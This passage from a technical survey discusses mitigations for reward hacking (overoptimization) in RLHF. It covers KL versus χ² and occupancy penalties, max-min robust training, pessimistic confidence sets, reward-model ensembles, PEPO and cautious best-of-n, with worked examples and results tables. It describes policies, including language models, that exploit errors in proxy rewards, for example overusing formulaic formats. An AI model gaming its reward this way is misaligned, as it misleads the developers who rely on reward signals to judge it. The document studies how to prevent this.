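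An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. A safe response has true reward 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare responses each have probability $1/(2n)$, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. All other responses have reward 0. The $n$ comparisons may well include neither rare response, and the fitted reward may then confuse the two. For $n=1{,}000$, the best policies for this mistaken reward give the following results.

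| Penalty | Probability of the safe response | Probability of the overrated rare response | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\lambda=0.05$ | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| KL, best weight (about 0.145) | 94% | 3% | 0.47 |
| χPO, $\lambda=0.05$ | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.497 |

In the first row, the KL-penalized policy gives the safe response less often than the reference policy does, even though the data favour that response. Huang and colleagues suggest that this explains why DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its training data. They also describe a more elaborate problem in which DPO fails at every penalty weight.

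The guarantee for χPO has two practical weaknesses. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as in earlier analyses of the Boltzmann model. The best penalty weight also depends on $C^*$, which is unknown in advance, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the weight from data. A weight chosen without knowing $C^*$ gives a weaker guarantee, proportional to $C^*$ instead of its square root.

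### Penalizing actions or occupancy

A small change in actions can lead to very different states, as in the insulin simulator. Suppose a robot starts in a workshop and leaves it permanently with probability 1% per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, it spends about half of its discounted time outside. If optimization raises the exit probability to 2%, the share rises to 66%.

A penalty on actions is very small for this change, because the KL divergence between the two policies' actions averages only 0.0013 per step. With $\gamma=0.999$ and exit probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the robot's time outside rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is a tenth as large. The χ² divergence between the state occupancy measures is about 0.11 in both cases.

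Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar four-state problem to prove that no penalty of this type on actions can guarantee an improvement. For any correlation below 1 between the inferred and true rewards, any standard divergence and any way of scaling it, they construct a problem where some policy raises the penalized objective but lowers true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two KL penalties are equivalent for a chatbot even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They are no longer equivalent when the model uses tools or talks to a person, since the next state then also depends on something outside the model.

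### A guarantee from correlation

Using an occupancy penalty still requires knowing how large the errors are. Laidlaw and colleagues express their size through the correlation $r$ between the inferred and true rewards on the reference policy's behaviour. An inferred reward counts as a proxy if $r$ is positive.

Standardize both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The inferred reward then equals $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance $1-r^2$. A policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, which gives the guarantee stated earlier. In the original units, with returns averaged per step, it suggests maximizing

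$$(1-\gamma)J_{\hat R}(\pi)-\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the inferred reward under the reference policy. Any policy with a higher value of this objective than the reference policy also has a higher true return.

For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both the inferred and the true reward, but no policy raises the objective above the reference policy's value. The policy that maximizes the objective is then safe but may be no better than the reference policy.

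Exact occupancy ratios are also impractical to compute in a large simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the current policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs $\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}})$. Their algorithm subtracts a multiple of the estimated ratio from the reward at each step and alternates between training the policy and training the discriminator.

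They tested the penalties on the traffic and insulin simulators and on a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, where the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy reward omits the political cost. In the language-model test, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the inferred reward and one with 8 billion supplied the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

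| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| χ² on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
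| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

All the penalties prevented the collapse, but only the occupancy penalties clearly improved on the reference policy in the epidemic and insulin tasks. In those two tasks, whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy mattered more than whether it used KL or χ². The χ² occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the available improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the epidemic task.

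GPT-4o mini also compared the optimized language model's answers with the original's. The χ² model won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five runs. The KL model had a similar median of 51.5%, but won only 12% in its worst run.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty weight by the true reward it produced. In traffic, the best χ² occupancy weight was 0.00004. Halving it made the results vary wildly between runs, and a weight of 0.00001 gave a true reward of about −54,000. The weight from the theory, $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, is a safer starting point. It is at most $\sigma$, which was about 0.0002 in traffic, and training with a weight of that size gave a true reward of −1,850, still better than the reference policy's.

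### Optimizing for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives the best return that can be guaranteed from correlation alone. It considers every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the inferred reward under the reference policy, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across them.

After standardizing, each such reward has the form $r\hat R+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$, where $U$ has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with $\hat R$. Let $G$ be the policy's gain in inferred reward, in standard deviations. The $r\hat R$ part contributes $rG$. In the worst case, $U$ is lowest where the policy has added probability for reasons unrelated to $\hat R$. The size of that unrelated shift is $\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}$, so

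$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ rG-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}.$$

The table compares this max-min bound with the earlier one at $r=0.9$.

| Inferred gain $G$ | χ² | Guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues | Max-min guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| 1.5 | 10 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| 2 | 50 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

The max-min bound is never lower than the other bound, but the improvement is small here. For policies with a positive inferred gain, both bounds are positive exactly when $G^2>(1-r^2)\chi^2$. The max-min bound therefore certifies no additional policies as better than the reference policy, although maximizing it can select a different policy.

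*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* experimentally compares max-min training with the χ² penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues, and also tests that penalty with a more thoroughly trained discriminator. The worst-case gains in the table are measured in standard deviations of the true reward and exclude behaviour that the reference policy never showed.

| | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Language model |
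|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case gain, χ² penalty | −19,600 | −5.3 million | −27.5 | −1.84 |
| Worst-case gain, better discriminator | −13,500 | −4.5 million | −8.8 | not tested |
| Worst-case gain, max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −0.10 |
| True reward, reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79,700 | 15.97 |
| True reward, χ² penalty | −666 | −12.8 | −49,700 | 16.51 |
| True reward, better discriminator | −799 | −11.1 | −48,300 | not tested |
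| True reward, max-min | −750 | −11.0 | −48,200 | 16.32 |

Max-min training greatly improved the worst case, which is what it optimizes. On the true reward, the original χ² penalty did better in the traffic and language-model tests, and max-min did better in the other two.

All the worst-case gains are negative, while the reference policy's is zero by definition. A perfect optimizer would never return a policy with a negative worst-case gain, so training must have ended far from the max-min optimum. Under the guarantee, these policies could still be worse than the reference policy by up to the amounts shown, so the evidence that they are better comes from the measured true rewards.

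One variant assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. This rules out many implausible rewards, and the worst-case gain became positive, at +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the epidemic. The variant also had the highest true reward in the epidemic, −9.9. But when the evaluation used the true reward's features, some of which were missing from training, the worst-case gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

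### What the guarantees require

The designer must know $r$ or a lower bound on it, and can estimate $r$ from the true rewards of a sample of reference behaviour. With 200 independent samples and an estimated correlation of 0.9, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 0.92. For $G=1.5$ and $\chi^2=10$, the guarantee falls from +0.14 at $r=0.9$ to −0.07 at $r=0.87$. The interval assumes roughly normal rewards, so it can be too narrow if the sample misses a rare, large error.

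A low assumed $r$ was not reliably safe in the max-min experiments, although in theory it should be, because it keeps the policy close to the reference policy. In the insulin task, assuming $r=0.1$ gave a true reward of −169,300, far below the reference policy's −79,700, while $r=0.8$ gave −33,300. In traffic, only two of the nine values tried, 0.3 and 0.4, beat the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* attributes poor results at low $r$ to excessive caution. But a fully cautious policy would match the reference policy, so imperfect training seems a likelier reason that some policies did worse. Anyone who uses the method should therefore measure the trained policy's true reward instead of relying on a low $r$.

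A poor reference policy also limits the possible gain. If the best outcome has reference probability $p$ in a one-step problem, always choosing it gives $\chi^2=1/p-1$. If $p$ is one in a million and $r=0.9$, the inferred reward would have to rise by about 436 standard deviations before either guarantee allowed that choice. The outcome might be a brilliant solution or an exploited error, and the correlation on ordinary behaviour does not show which. The penalty therefore works best when the reference policy is already good. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reference policy is nearly optimal, so is any policy that scores higher than it does on their objective.

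Even a high correlation between the proxy and the true reward on reference behaviour does not limit the proxy's error on behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The exact χ² divergence is infinite for any policy that shows such behaviour, so an exact penalty would rule it out, but a discriminator gives a finite estimate and so a finite penalty. In the traffic task, the policy trained with the original χ² penalty spent about 0.04% of its time on state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited, while the max-min policy spent none. In the epidemic and insulin tasks, the discriminators found no such behaviour in any policy, but *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* warns that they may have failed to detect it.

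## Optimizing a cautious estimate of the reward

A penalty for leaving the reference policy discourages every unfamiliar response, even one whose reward can be inferred reliably because the data thoroughly cover the features it combines. Pessimistic methods instead lower the inferred reward only where the data leave it uncertain, then maximize the lowered reward as usual.

Suppose people compared each of two answers with the same standard answer, whose reward we set to zero. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the best-fitting reward of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its wins to its losses. The standard error of this estimate is about $\sqrt{1/\text{wins} + 1/\text{losses}}$.

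| Answer | Wins | Inferred reward | Standard error | Two standard errors lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 1.12 | −0.85 |

Plain maximization picks B and pessimism picks A. An answer no better than the standard one wins at least 4 of 5 comparisons 19% of the time. With 20 such answers in the pool, there is a 98% chance that at least one has a higher inferred reward than A.

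Pessimism can also lead to the worse choice here. If B's true win rate is 80%, choosing A loses 0.54 in reward. At that win rate, B would need about 55 comparisons before its lower estimate passed A's.

### Confidence sets around a fitted reward

Zhu and colleagues extend this calculation to rewards of the form $\theta\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ lists the known features of a response. Around the fitted $\hat\theta$ they draw a confidence set, which is narrow in directions that many comparisons have tested and wide in the others. A policy's pessimistic value is the lowest value that any $\theta$ in the set gives it:

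$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta\cdot x_\pi - f\sqrt{x_\pi^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_\pi}, \qquad x_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi] - v.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ averages the products of feature differences between the compared responses, and the radius $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons. The vector $v$ contains the features of a baseline response. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so without a baseline, the reward of even a thoroughly tested response could look completely uncertain. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as $v$.

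The best action in the four-action problem appears in none of the comparisons, so a distance penalty would exclude it. But the comparisons can still be used to estimate precisely how much its reward differs from the third action's. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of that difference is about 0.02. The true difference is 0.1, so the lower estimate of it is typically about 0.06, which is still positive, and a pessimistic method picks the best action.

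If the confidence set contains the true $\theta$, the pessimistic value never exceeds the true gain over the baseline. The penalty lemma then gives

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi) \le 2f\sqrt{x_{\pi^*}^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_{\pi^*}}.$$

As with the distance penalties, the bound depends only on the coverage of the good policy $\pi^*$.

The theoretical radius is too large for most practical purposes. It contains the factor $2 + e^{b} + e^{-b}$, where $b$ is the largest possible size of a reward, and this factor is about 150 at $b = 5$. Zhu and colleagues also note that it may not be possible to implement the algorithm directly when the reward is a neural network. Researchers therefore use rougher measures of uncertainty for language models.

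### Ensembles of reward models

The most common of these measures is disagreement among several reward models. Suppose five models score two responses.

| Rule for combining scores | Ordinary response (1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1) | Odd response (1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6, 6.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.0 | 0.8 |

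Only the plain mean gives the highest score to the odd response, which a single model overrates. The last rule depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Its weight therefore needs retuning for each new set of reward models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first systematic tests on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with five reward models instead of one. All five started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, with different random seeds. In some runs, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

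For best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Optimizing the minimum or the mean minus variance led to no overoptimization, but optimizing the plain mean did when labels were noisy.

Coste and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times larger, 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold reward.

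Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more guarded conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 outputs, they ranked a different one first more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies.

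Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often and shared mistakes. When one model picked the best of $n$ responses, others with the same pretraining seed also overrated that response, compared with models from other pretraining runs. So ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single models.

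Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate the problem. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Every ensemble member rewarded these habits, so disagreement among the members did not reveal them.

Disagreement between the models can greatly understate their error because it doesn't reflect the errors they share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance $a^2$ and an independent part with variance $b^2$. Averaging $k$ models leaves an error variance of $a^2 + b^2/k$, but the spread between models reflects only $b^2$. With $a^2 = 0.9$, $b^2 = 0.1$ and five models, the typical error of the average is 0.96 and the typical spread is 0.32. Adding more models barely changes either number.

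Reward models fitted to comparisons can differ by an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the lowest of five scores may come from the model with the lowest constant. To fix this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

Running five reward models takes about five times the computation of running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead put three output layers on one shared network and reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. But output layers that share a network may be more likely to make the same errors, and a comparison based on gold reward from a related model could miss them.

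### Ensembles for direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, so an ensemble has to combine policies. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose PEPO in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the same base model on each, using a slightly more conservative version of the DPO objective. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the *lowest* probability that any ensemble member gives it, after a correction that puts the members on a common baseline.

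Suppose one member gives a strange answer 60% of the time and a normal one 40%, while another gives them 2% and 98% of the time. Ignoring the correction, the minima are 2% and 40%, so after rescaling to sum to 100%, the combined policy gives the strange answer about 5% of the time. One can sample from this policy by drawing a response from the first member and accepting it with probability equal to the minimum divided by the first member's probability. Sampling takes longer when the members disagree, because more draws are rejected.

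Barla and colleagues prove that the regret, with the KL penalty counted as part of the objective, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|X|\,|A|^2}{N}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R_{\max}$. Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $|X|$ the number of prompts and $|A|$ the number of responses. $C^*$ again measures coverage of the good policy only. Unlike χPO, the method does not need to know which policy wrote the responses in the data. This matters because developers often train on responses from other companies' models, whose probabilities they cannot see.

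The bound applies to small problems where the learner can treat every response separately, since $|A|^2$ is enormous for text. The theorem also requires 35 ensemble members for ten prompts, ten responses and 95% confidence, which is more than people would usually train.

In the experiments, two or three members were enough. Ordinary DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes over the data and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, with each method at its best epoch.

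| Base model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These results come from a faster version that takes the minimum token by token, which the theorem does not strictly cover. Two of the models got worse when the ensemble had too many members, because each member then learned from less data. PEPO produces a sampling procedure rather than a single trained network, so it is unsuitable as an intermediate stage of training. Its members all start from the same base model, so the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found are likely to occur here too.

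### Cautious best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ uses one number both to find good responses and to limit optimization. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called inference-time pessimism. It samples from the policy that is optimal under a χ² penalty, without any training:

1. Draw $n$ responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $c$ at which the weights $\max\{0, (\hat R - c)/\lambda\}$ average one.
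3. Go through a set of draws and accept each with probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance.

Suppose four sampled responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the cutoff is 0.2, and the responses have target probabilities of 0%, 17%, 25% and 58%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the cutoff rises to 0.5, and the method always returns the response that scored 0.9.

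For a suitable $\lambda$, the regret is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, which matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant. With $R_{\max} = 1$, a reward error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and coverage $C = 10$, $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for the corresponding bound on best-of-$n$. Achieving the lower bound on regret takes about 300 draws instead of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. At a fixed $\lambda$, further draws never weaken the guarantee, so the user can choose $\lambda$ based on how cautious they want to be and $n$ based on the available compute.

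Huang and colleagues compared best-of-$n$ with inference-time pessimism on mathematics and science questions at $n = 8{,}192$. With the weakest reward model, best-of-$n$ lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. Across the twelve combinations of task and reward model tested with one language model, pessimism was more accurate in eight and less accurate by under one point in the other four. Many of the differences were within the noise. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best $\lambda$ for each case but a single, very large $n$.

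This method still penalizes all rare responses alike, which Yu and colleagues argue makes it too conservative. They propose "caution", which estimates uncertainty separately for each response. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, so its squared error $\alpha$ measures how unfamiliar a response is. Best-of-$n$ then selects the response with the highest $\hat R - \lambda\alpha$. Training the network requires prompts and sampled responses but no labels.

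The table gives accuracy at the best $n$ and then at $n = 512$. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on grade-school mathematics.

| Selection by | Grade-school mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus unfamiliarity | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

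On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward worked best, which suggests that much of the gain comes from choosing typical, correctly formatted answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, while the cautious estimate ranked it 996th. Favoring typical answers would work poorly on questions where the typical answer is wrong.

Larger predictors matched the reward model's activations more closely but led to slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted the activations for unusual responses well. Predicting the output of a random network instead, a standard way to detect novelty, worked much less well.

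Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simplified linear model. Responses are normally distributed vectors, and the inferred reward equals the true one plus a spurious part that depends only on directions irrelevant to the true reward. Let the true reward have standard deviation 1 and the spurious part standard deviation $s$. If $M_n$ is the expected highest of $n$ standard normal draws, roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$, then

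$$\text{best possible choice} = M_n, \qquad \text{best-of-}n = \frac{M_n}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

The shortfall of best-of-$n$ therefore grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. The shortfall from optimizing the cautious estimate stays below a constant, so the advantage of caution also grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. With $s = 1$, one spurious direction and a perfect measure of unfamiliarity, that constant is 0.80. The shortfall of best-of-$n$ passes 0.80 near $n = 200$ and reaches 0.95 at $n = 1{,}000$.

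True reward never falls in this model, even under plain best-of-$n$, so the theorem does not describe the collapse in the experiments. The theorem also assumes that the predictor's training data contain no variation in the spurious directions. In the experiments, Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on ordinary samples from the same language model, and those samples could well contain such variation.

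### Planning against a posterior

With few demonstrations, a Bayesian can keep a posterior over reward functions instead of a single estimate. But maximizing the average return over that posterior does not make the policy cautious. Return is linear in the reward, so this gives the same policy as maximizing return under the average reward, however wide the posterior is.

A risk-averse planner judges a plan by the reward functions in the posterior under which the plan does badly. Suppose a shortcut gains a robot 5 units of reward but crosses a surface that appears in none of the demonstrations. The posterior gives a 90% chance that the surface is harmless and a 10% chance that crossing it loses 20 units.

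| Criterion | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Average over the whole posterior | +3 |
| Average over the worst 50% | +1 |
| Average over the worst 20% | −5 |
| Average over the worst 10% | −15 |

The average over the worst fraction is called the conditional value at risk. Here the planner avoids the shortcut if that fraction is below 40%. As with comparisons, the planner should measure returns relative to some known behaviour, because the demonstrations cannot determine constants in the reward.

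Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies this reasoning to a hand-written reward. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. If none of those environments contained lava, many values for lava fit the evidence equally well. A risk-averse planner then avoids lava in a new environment, even though the written reward doesn't penalize it. This works only if the posterior covers lava as a feature and the prior gives some probability to lava being bad.

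### When the human model is wrong

All these methods measure uncertainty under an assumed model of human behavior. If the model is wrong, more data can make the learner more certain of the wrong reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they notice only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

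Suppose the shopper would prefer the cheap pack by 1 but never notices it. The robot considers two possibilities, that the shopper prefers the flashy pack by 1 or the cheap pack by 1, and initially considers them equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, each purchase of the flashy pack multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers it by $e$.

| Purchases | Belief that the shopper prefers the flashy pack | Posterior standard deviation of the preference | Actual error of the posterior mean |
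|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.16 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.01 | 2.00 |

The measured uncertainty falls almost to zero while the error doubles, so a risk-averse planner with this posterior buys the flashy pack as confidently as any other. A confidence set likewise shrinks around the wrong value, and an ensemble's predictions converge on it because its members all learn from the same misleading purchases. A network's prediction error is also low for flashy packs, since its training data includes them.

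Such mistakes are sometimes harmless. Freedman and colleagues simulated single demonstrations in four small grids and introduced random errors into the robot's assumption about which routes the person considered. The median regret was zero for every type of error, because the best policy often stayed the same. Some types of error made the posterior overconfident, and others made it underconfident.

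The worst cases occurred when the two sets of routes only partly overlapped and only the robot considered the best route. The person's choice could then look like the worst available, which led the robot to infer the opposite of the true reward. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so crossed lava that a better route avoided. The robot inferred the reward poorly, but it was also less certain than it would have been with the right assumption, so a cautious planner might have limited the damage.

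### What still helps

Considering a wider set of human models can prevent this false confidence. Suppose the robot assigns a 10% prior probability to the shopper not having noticed the cheap pack. Ten flashy purchases in a row would be surprising from someone who saw both packs and chose by the Boltzmann rule, but not from someone who saw only the flashy one. After ten purchases, the robot's probability that the shopper prefers the flashy pack is then 58% instead of 99.995%. Because the robot remains uncertain, the cautious methods work again. However, the designer has to think of the right alternative, and the extra models slow inference even when the original model was correct.

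Another kind of feedback can then resolve the question. If someone puts both packs in front of the shopper, the robot knows the options. After three choices of the cheap pack, the probability of the flashy pack under the wider model falls from 58% to 6.5%. Under the narrow model it is still 99.9%, so new feedback has little effect on a learner that is already overconfident.

The form of the feedback can also cancel a particular bias. Lee and colleagues consider raters whose numerical scores are shifted by an unknown amount for each prompt, perhaps because some topics make them more generous. Their error bound for fitting the scores directly contains a term that more data cannot remove. Fitting the differences between scores for the same prompt eliminates that term. Fitting differences does not help with a bias that varies between responses, such as a preference for confident answers, and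 for linear rewards it can increase the noise.

Some errors can be detected because a person does something that the assumed human model rules out. When this happens, Freedman and colleagues recommend returning to a safe baseline policy.

Distance penalties still limit the loss in true reward when nothing reveals the error. Suppose a shopping assistant starts out buying each of two packs half the time, then optimizes a wrong reward that rates the flashy pack higher by 1. Without a penalty, it always buys the flashy pack and loses 0.5 in true reward. A KL penalty with $\lambda = 1$ limits the share of flashy packs to 73% and the loss to 0.23. The penalty's weight has to reflect the total error, estimated from independent judgements of true reward. A weight based on the posterior's spread would shrink as the posterior narrowed, even if the error didn't.

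### The cost of caution

Caution reduces the true reward whenever the uncertain option is better, as with answer B. The loss can be as large as the margin the learner subtracts from that option, so an overly wide margin can lose a lot of reward. Coste and colleagues warn that taking the minimum of an ensemble can reduce performance for this reason, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that it performed worse than taking the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

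A cautious policy also avoids the responses whose labels would be most informative. If new labels come only from its own outputs, answer B may never get its 55 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest doing the opposite when collecting data, by asking people about the pairs whose difference in reward is most uncertain. A designer can gather labels this way and use the pessimistic estimate for the policy that people will use.
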